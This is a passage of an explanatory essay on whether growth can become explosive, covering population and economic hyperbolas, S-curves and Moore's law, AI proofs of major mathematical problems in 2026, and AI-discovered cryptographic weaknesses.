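Supporters of the explosive-growth argument think it survives the failed forecast. In their view, a feedback loop worked for thousands of years and stopped when richer societies stopped producing more people. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that AI might restart the loop by turning money directly into researchers, without waiting for anyone to have children. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* extends the argument to robots, with more output paying for more machines, which produce still more output. Economists use growth models with automated labour to estimate how fast such an economy might grow.

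The comparison is weakened by the fact that the old loop added people who could farm, build and run experiments as well as think, while an AI researcher without a body adds only the thinking. 80,000 Hours accepts that without robots the explosion would fizzle out once adding more disembodied intelligence stopped being useful.

The link from people to ideas may also have weakened before the demographic transition had finished. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Over roughly that period, the world's population grew more than sixfold. Kremer's simplest equation implies that technology should now be improving more than six times as fast as in the 1870s, but income growth in those economies shows no such acceleration.

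The economist Charles Jones offered an answer, which Kremer takes up. If each advance makes the next one harder, a steadily growing population produces steady rather than accelerating technological progress. This makes the modern record less puzzling, but it also means that a large, one-off increase in the number of AI researchers would give only a temporary boost unless their number kept growing.

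However, Jones's version doesn't rule out a restored loop. In an extreme case that Kremer considers, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. As long as output still turns into people, the population's percentage growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of its size. That is weaker than strict proportionality, but it means the number of people added each year rises with roughly the five-thirds power, and by Moravec's rule any power above 1 is enough for a singularity. So the case for an explosion can survive diminishing returns of this kind if more output really does produce more researchers. The case would be much harder to sustain if those researchers spent most of their time waiting for laboratories.

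### The same curve with money instead of people

Population growth has slowed more than economic growth has, so David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) repeats the exercise with the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its figures start in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. A hyperbola fits these figures very well too.

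Roodman hoped that allowing for chance would make the infinity less inevitable. He added random shocks to his model to represent events like the Black Death, then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by the year 5000. But in nearly all the simulations that start from the real economy of 2019, it explodes this century. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability in the model that no explosion ever happens is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

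That last figure is best read as a warning about the model. It measures how certain the explosion is if the equation is right, and leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years had the same limitation. Roodman himself calls the predicted future impossible. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the infinities disappear if the model lets the economy affect its natural resources, and an explosion can then turn into a collapse.

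He also tested how well the model predicts each period from the ones before it. Although the curve looks smooth across twelve thousand years, the model underpredicted the Industrial Revolution. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of the simulated paths. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

### Was there ever a hyperbola?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts both the early data and the hyperbolic fit. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and many of the older figures come from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they did not often pull their numbers out of the sky. Roodman's economic series can't serve as an independent check, since before about 1800 it mostly reflects population.

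Kremer's own table partly supports Garfinkel's doubts. In the thousand years after 4000 BC, a population of 7 million grew by about 0.07% a year. In the thousand years after AD 1, the population started at 170 million, about 24 times as large, but grew by only about 0.04% a year. If growth were hyperbolic, it would have been much faster in the later period. Growth did speed up enormously between prehistory and the twentieth century, but these figures don't show a steady acceleration, and much of the apparent fit depends on growth after 1700.

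The economist Robin Hanson sees the record as a few long eras of exponential growth with abrupt changes between them. According to figures Hutter quotes from him, the economy doubled every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. If machine intelligence brings another such change, Hanson expects the economy to double every month, or possibly every week.

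Farming made growth about 280 times faster and industry made it 60 times faster. Speeding up today's 15-year doubling by either factor gives a doubling time between three weeks and three months. Monthly doubling falls within that range, but weekly doubling would require a bigger speedup than either farming or industry produced.

Roodman's difficulty fitting the nineteenth century favours Hanson's reading, because a smooth curve would miss a sharp break. But two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and they don't show when a third would come. With hyperbolic growth, people would at least have some warning, because growth would speed up all the way. In Hanson's account, growth could stay at its familiar rate until shortly before the economy went from doubling in 15 years to doubling in a month.

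## Moore's law and the S-curve objection

World population stopped accelerating because people had smaller families, long before it reached any physical ceiling. Critics of runaway technological growth usually do expect a ceiling, arguing that every exponential turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. Moore's law is the obvious test because it is the best-known exponential in technology and people have predicted its end for decades. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and Intel's processors kept close to that pace for about four decades.

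### One S-curve after another

Believers in a singularity can accept that Moore's law must end. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described it as an S-curve that would end by 2019 at the latest. He claimed that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limits, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in his series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time itself had shrunk, from every three years before 1950 to about every year by 2001. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, possibly built from carbon nanotubes.

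Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's top gaming card of late 2022 cost roughly that much in 2001 dollars and performed about 7 × 10¹⁴ simple 8-bit operations a second, about a thirtieth of the forecast. That shortfall amounts to a delay of about five years if computing power doubles every year, as he assumed, or about ten if it doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

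In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replied that the whole series must level off too, since small S-curves often add up to a larger one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

Kurzweil takes the shrinking gaps between technologies as a sign of acceleration, but Modis can take them as a sign of exhaustion, so the gaps alone don't show which theory is right. In Modis's scheme, the small S-curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end. By that reasoning, a worker loading trucks who sees the names on computer boxes change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

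Kurzweil's book uses a list of milestones that Modis compiled, from the Big Bang to the Internet. When Modis fitted an exponential curve to the list, it predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. A logistic curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Two decades after his original forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared.

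That counts against the exponential, but the logistic hasn't predicted very well either. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) now lists AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years ahead of the earlier schedule. Modis places AI at the peak of the curve and expects the next cluster around 2050, with diminishing returns after that. The result depends heavily on what he counts as a milestone. In 2012, he himself wondered whether recent events seem crowded together only because people remember them better.

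### Why early data cannot find the ceiling

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling the quantity has reached. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level and the quantity at first doubles every two years.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Logistic growth rate, as a share of its initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
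| 6.7 | 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 11.4 | 50 | 53 | 95% |
| 13.6 | 100 | 111 | 90% |
| 16.8 | 250 | 333 | 75% |
| 19.9 | 500 | 999 | 50% |
| 26.3 | 900 | 8,991 | 10% |

After more than eleven years and 50-fold growth, the growth rate is still 95% of what it was at the start. Someone whose measurements are off by 5% could not distinguish this ceiling from one a thousand times higher or from no ceiling.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that an S-curve's ceiling can be impossible to predict from early growth, even when the data contain no noise. The logistic equation assumes that the percentage growth rate falls gradually from the beginning. If it starts to fall only at half the ceiling, growth up to that point is exactly exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements contain no information about where it will stop. The spread of a new product may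 work like this, because sales to early enthusiasts reveal little about how many other people will buy it.

Curve-fitting software still estimates where an S-curve will level off, but the estimate tends to be too low. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting settings allow. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, later forecasts kept putting the turning point later, until the actual turning point arrived.

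Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts that the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to US census figures from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million people. The 2020 census counted 331 million. Modis's own fits to world population show how much the ceiling depends on the period chosen. His fit to data since 1950 levels off at around 9 billion, while his fit to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, in about 2700.

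A new example came from AI in February 2026. The research organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the AI succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR had found that this horizon was doubling every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models and concluded that growth had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. They minimised absolute rather than percentage error, which lets the few newest models dominate the fit.

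OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and both continued the exponential, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that exponentials eventually become S-curves, but not necessarily when someone analyses them. It gives solar power as another example, since official forecasters expected year after year that growth would level off, but it continued.

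Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that time horizons were still growing exponentially in data running to May 2026. They doubt the measure more than the trend. For AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them thirty, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The choice of tasks may therefore partly explain why such a curve bends or doesn't.

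Ge and colleagues admit that data alone can't rule out either curve. Their second argument is better than their first. It treats an AI's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the later training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves looks roughly exponential, as in Kurzweil's law, for as long as new ones keep arriving, and flattens after the last. Both sides could accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether another breakthrough is coming, and curve fitting can't settle that.

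A convincing argument that progress will hit a ceiling therefore has to explain what would cause it, and even a good explanation may apply only to current methods. Because the amount of oil in the ground is finite, the geologist M. King Hubbert argued in 1956 that US production would peak around 1970, and he was correct. Fracking later made it possible to extract oil from rock that older wells couldn't exploit, and production passed the old record in 2018.

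A limit on growth is also little reassurance if it is high. In the table, the quantity grows 500-fold before its percentage growth rate has halved. Ord similarly argues that hyperbolic growth might describe an intelligence explosion for only a short time, yet capability could still increase by many orders of magnitude in that time.

### What happened to chips

Chips did hit a limit in the mid-2000s, on their speed rather than the number of transistors. For decades designers had lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so they could pack in more of them and run them faster without overheating the chip. But at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, and eventually designers couldn't lower the voltage any further. Intel's fastest desktop processors had gone from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. The company then cancelled its 4-gigahertz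 model, and twenty years later its fastest chips reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts. Kurzweil had counted on each generation to double both the number of transistors and their speed, but speed stopped doubling within a few years of his essay.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, and a modern graphics chip has thousands. The extra processors speed up only work that programmers can divide among them, as Amdahl pointed out in 1967. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time, so AI gained enormously, while many ordinary programs gained little. An S-curve forecast for clock speed would therefore have been correct but almost useless for predicting the future of AI.

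In 2012, Modis forecast that transistor counts would follow an S-curve and reach their ceiling by the late 2020s, after at most an eightfold increase. Intel's new server processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors, which puts his limit at about 25 billion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. That figure is for an Apple processor made of two joined chips, but either chip alone exceeds Modis's limit.

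Modis's more general argument fails here too. He held that a growth process has no serious effect on society until it has covered roughly a tenth of the distance to its ceiling, so at most about a 14-fold increase is left by the time people worry about an explosion. Computers clearly had a serious effect on society by 2000, when a new desktop processor had 42 million transistors, and Apple's chip has about 2,700 times as many.

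### Eighteen times the researchers

Moore's law lasted so long partly because the industry kept putting more people and money into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher fell steeply even as chip density kept growing exponentially.

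Thorstad, a philosopher, uses this finding to argue against the idea that self-improving AI would quickly leave people far behind. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Replacing the angler doesn't help, because the pond would still be short of easy fish. He argues that even a mild decline in returns becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that transistor counts grew 33-million-fold in fifty years without making computers 33 million times more intelligent.

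The usual reply is that AI would supply the growing effort. The forecaster Jaime Sevilla, commenting on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a digest of Thorstad's paper, argues that growth can still be hyperbolic if AI can do most economically useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, much as Kremer's population loop could continue despite diminishing returns. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He lists them as one of five reasons for doubt, and thinks supporters of the singularity haven't offered a strong enough argument to overcome them.

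We can use the figure of 18 to estimate how much these diminishing returns would matter. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. In the thought experiment with designers who run on their own chips, each interval is then 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and speed becomes infinite after about 4.7 years instead of four.

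So returns that diminish at the historical rate barely delay the explosion, and Thorstad's argument from compounding is much weaker than it sounds, at least for chips. But the calculation assumes that thinking is the only input. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by wages, so some of the 18-fold increase paid for laboratories and equipment, which faster thinking doesn't provide. Returns could also fall more steeply as transistors approach the size of atoms. Thorstad has a stronger argument in another of his five reasons, which is that a single step that doesn't speed up can hold back everything else.

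### Design, factories and memory

AI already speeds up parts of chip design. In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that its software could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the method for several generations of its AI chips, though other researchers dispute how much it improves on conventional tools. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that redrawing the company's library of basic circuits for a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year, but that an AI program running on a couple of graphics chips could do 92% of the library in a few days.

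These speed-ups are very large, but each applies to a single task. Engineers still have to decide what the chip should do, check that the design works and wait for the factory. Making an advanced chip takes about three months, because the silicon goes through hundreds of steps of coating, exposure, etching and cleaning. That is three times the one-month minimum in the thought experiment. An existing production line also can't keep delivering doublings, because they eventually require smaller transistors, which need new machines.

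The machines and buildings take even longer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototypes of its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, in 2006, but phones with chips printed that way didn't go on sale until 2019. Better thinking could shorten these delays somewhat, since some of the time went into solving problems and correcting mistakes. But concrete would still have to set, mirrors would still need polishing, and a design made in an afternoon would wait as long for production as one that took two years.

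In 2026 the queue for chips became visible to the general public. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and their orders left less for phones and PCs. The market researcher IDC expected phone prices to rise and shipments to fall. AI developers had the money to buy more memory, but memory factories take more than a few months to build. The shortage also holds back AI research, which needs chips for its experiments.

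Slow chip factories make it unlikely that chips will improve overnight, but they don't rule out fast progress in AI, because software can improve while the factories catch up.

### Why steady growth can look sudden

People underestimate exponential growth even when its rate is steady. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked where it would stand five years later. At the same growth rate it would reach about 22,000, but most participants guessed less than a tenth of that. In a 1978 study, Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that showing people more data points didn't improve their forecasts, so watching growth more closely doesn't correct the error by itself.

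Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast cases would multiply, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing. Specialists can underestimate rapid change too. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that forecasts made on 14 January for the year's progress in AI software engineering looked much too conservative a month later.

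Whether growth looks sudden depends on the size of what is growing as well as its growth rate. Kurzweil gives the example of the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and seemed to come from nowhere.

Steady growth can also bring an old idea to the point where it becomes useful. Researchers had known how to train neural networks since the 1980s, but their computers were too slow and their datasets too small for most practical purposes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one for less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. It won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Graphics chips had been improving steadily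 for years, but the result shocked many people who worked on image recognition.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, finds the shape of the curve reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. He is right about the shape, since an exponential looks the same from every point. But this is true however fast it grows, so the shape can't show whether people will keep up.

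That depends on the doubling time, which Altman expects to change. In the same essay he writes that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. Under Moore's law, chips double in power while a parliament spends two years on a bill about computers. With a decade's progress in each year, they would become a thousand times as powerful in that time.

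## Mathematics and cryptography in 2026

Mathematics comes closer than any other field to the thought experiment's assumption that thinking is the only bottleneck, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Chip designers, for example, have to wait for a factory however fast they think. If faster thinking can make progress seem to happen overnight in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

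Lean is the most important proof-checking software. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct. Someone writes each step of an argument in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the step only if it follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. Translating a proof into Lean used to take teams of volunteers. By September 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), AI could write the code, and Anthropic's translation of the entire proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir". Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so experts still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

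### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

In January 2024 Manon Bischoff, a science editor, predicted that AI would need "a few years" before it could compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard that July, though they spent up to three days on some problems. A year later an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the students' nine-hour time limit, as Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Wins Gold at International Math Olympiad*.

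Unlike olympiad problems, open problems have no known solutions. In late 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved one without human help, using techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry (The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). On 20 May 2026 OpenAI settled a better-known problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

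That summer an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a particular function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the employee mostly sent encouragement. It raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This didn't prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

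Solutions to famous problems began to appear in September. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Even 2,000 agents would have worked a total of 176,000 hours, about as many as 88 people work in a year.

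They could build on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun for attacking such equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent months extending that programme with AI and with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach, but OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

The day after that announcement, OpenAI's models produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Translating the proof into Lean took until 16 October, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Five outside physicists then checked that the roughly one million lines of code addressed the right problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, though they did not claim to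 fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," the physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If he is right, a shortage of people capable of the work delayed the proof by thirty years. The other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", requires showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for that and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

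The physicist and blogger Peter Woit denies that the result counts as half of the problem. He points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description excludes "weak existence", which means proving that the theory exists without establishing enough of its properties. He objects only to what OpenAI's proof covers and does not challenge its validity.

On 6 November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which two computer scientists posed in 2008. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. David Turturean built the research system, gave it the problem and checked the output. The system found a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved it twice, according to Root.cz's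 *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The proof assistant Lean verified the proof. Before the announcement, the company showed the proof to specialists, who were able to explain the result. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, considered the proof correct but wrote that he didn't fully understand it (UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*).

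Proving the Riemann hypothesis itself took about six weeks. Alpöge started in earnest on 6 October, the day OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version. He steered the search and Claude developed the arguments, until the decisive step came on 15 November (Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)). He released 17.4 million lines of Lean on 20 November, and the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. Two independent programs checked the exported proof, one in about 3 minutes and the other in about 28. Reading the code at five seconds a line would take a person twelve years of full-time work.

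Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, and they are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, AI was ahead by months at most, and its larger advantage was that others could check its result faster.

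Experts had an easier start with OpenAI's October proof of the weaker version, which came with a 199-page AI-written paper in ordinary language and equations. Researchers have been frustrated by how AI explains its arguments, but such a paper is easier to follow than a mass of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

### A steady climb and a sudden collapse

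Most forecasters failed to predict the autumn's results. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Jonathan Keating of Oxford called even the October result "a colossal shock", Hindustan Times reported.

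Timothy Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that tries to make computers find proofs the way people do. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that the group had always known language models might overtake its approach, but had not expected it to happen so fast.

Measured abilities had risen more evenly. DeepMind's geometry program could solve 54% of the olympiad's geometry questions from 2000 to 2024 when it appeared in January 2024, and its successor could solve 84% by February 2025. The gold-level score came next, followed by solutions to an obscure open problem, a fairly well-known one and a Millennium problem, all within about fourteen months. People who followed these results had some warning, even though a count of famous problems solved by AI would have shown no progress until the middle of 2026.

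The ease of checking proofs helps explain why the problems were solved so abruptly. Suppose a company makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem and Lean rejects every wrong answer. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the company has about a 1% chance of finding a proof. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is about 10%, at 1 in 1,000 it is 63%, and at 1 in 100 success is almost certain. A model can therefore be very unlikely to succeed on any single attempt and still solve the problem. Real attempts aren't independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but the principle holds whenever a correct answer is easy to recognise.

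Keating said the October proof used many ideas people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Mathematicians had built up a backlog of such problems over decades, and many of them came within reach at about the same time. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once that month. Understanding AI counts 706, while Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, puts the number at over 350.

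The autumn's pace may not last, because a backlog can run out. The mass gap could be an early example of a problem that known methods can't solve. The Riemann proof may be evidence against a slowdown, since Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof was new theory and how much was a combination of existing techniques.

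For research mathematicians, the change was close to overnight in the sense that matters for policy, because each new result arrived before they had understood the last. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements were 73 days apart. People outside the field read about the results in the news and carried on much as before, since the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to have immediate practical uses.

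### What machines did not speed up

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that companies treat this as the goal when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems were useful partly because solving them used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. That process takes time and depends on people. The medallists fear that a flood of verified statements could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

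More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Gowers declined. He agrees there is a crisis, but thinks there have always been some mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems and others who solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to the first group and didn't want to tell it that its temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding change. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

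Nguyen's precedent is a good one, but people built that proof over decades, and many of them understood the parts they had written. Nobody understands any part of the Riemann proof from having written it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. AI has removed the main bottleneck to producing true statements, but if the product of mathematics is understanding, the bottleneck is now how fast people can learn, and a faster prover adds to the proofs they have yet to understand.

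Better explanations would shorten that queue. Alpöge withheld Claude's account of the proof in ordinary language, calling it an unreadable "travesty". News reports put its length at more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft guide for other mathematicians within two days. After the physicists' committee released the Yang–Mills code, other groups used AI agents to turn it into readable documents within hours. AI may therefore get much better at explaining mathematics, but people would still need time to read what it writes.

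People also chose most of the questions. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, argues in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the Yang–Mills problem suited AI because the target was fixed, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer. A theory of quantum gravity has none of these, since physicists don't agree on what they would have to prove. Claude's summer result is a partial exception, because Claude found a worthwhile question that its user hadn't asked, though that question was closely related to a very famous one.

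Institutions are slower still. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers awarding a prize (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). Its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American.

Credit is also in dispute. Tao and the other medallists complain that AI solutions often come out too quickly to cite the earlier work behind them, which raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. The Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI's proof didn't properly credit earlier human work. Credit affects the pace of research because it decides who gets jobs, and Tao worries that young mathematicians may lose years of work when a company publishes first.

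Computing costs vary widely. Claude's summer result took 31 million output tokens, which would have cost about $775 at Anthropic's late-2025 price for its best public model. Reading papers and running checks would have added to that, but a university department could probably afford it. Few departments could pay to run thousands of agents for 88 hours, and the strongest models are often available only inside the companies that make them. A handful of companies can therefore decide which of the hardest problems get a serious attempt.

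### Broken codes and slow repairs

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A better method for solving one of them weakens the systems that rely on it, even if no person understands why the method works. Most new theorems outside cryptography are less urgent, and people can take years to understand them.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST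 chose to withstand future quantum computers.

Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the discoveries took. Where the companies or researchers gave a figure, the autumn's mathematical results took between a few days and six weeks. Replacing cryptography normally takes far longer. NIST began its search for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. A 2022 US presidential memorandum set a goal of completing most of the government's move to post-quantum methods by 2035, and Britain's cybersecurity agency later set the same year for its national timetable.

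Replacing SHA-1, a method for detecting whether someone has altered a file, has taken even longer. Researchers published a serious weakness in it in 2005, but web browsers stopped trusting website certificates based on it only around 2017, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to remove the rest. Software companies can update a browser overnight, but cryptography is also built into bank machines, cars and industrial equipment, some of which has no easy way to receive an update. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one. Many organisations also have no list of where they use cryptography.

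Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems off the old cryptographic methods in the first half of 2027, instead of "several years out". Much of the usual delay must therefore come from low priority, at least in companies with plenty of engineers and fairly new equipment. A hospital with twenty-year-old machines can't speed up as much, and the old methods will remain on the internet until the slowest organisations replace them.

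The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Their argument is supported by the fact that two rivals separately found weaknesses within months, since any laboratory with similarly strong models might do so next. A pause could still help if those laboratories are a year behind and defenders use the year well.

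Fortunately, cryptographers had already developed replacements to protect against quantum computers. Without that earlier threat, the search for new standards might only be starting now. But the replacements rest on the same kind of evidence as the methods they replace. In their statement, the companies describe this evidence as "surviving repeated attempts to break them", and until recently those attempts came from a fairly small number of human experts. If AI can fit decades of attempts into a few weeks, twenty years without a successful attack is a weaker reason to trust any system, including the new ones.

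## From protein structures to approved medicines

A computer can check a proof, but checking a medicine still requires giving it to people and waiting. AI has largely solved the first problem on the path to an approved drug, which is working out a protein's shape. The path ends with trials in hospitals, which can go only as fast as the human body responds. Timing each step shows how much of the delay came from thinking.

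### Two hundred million structures

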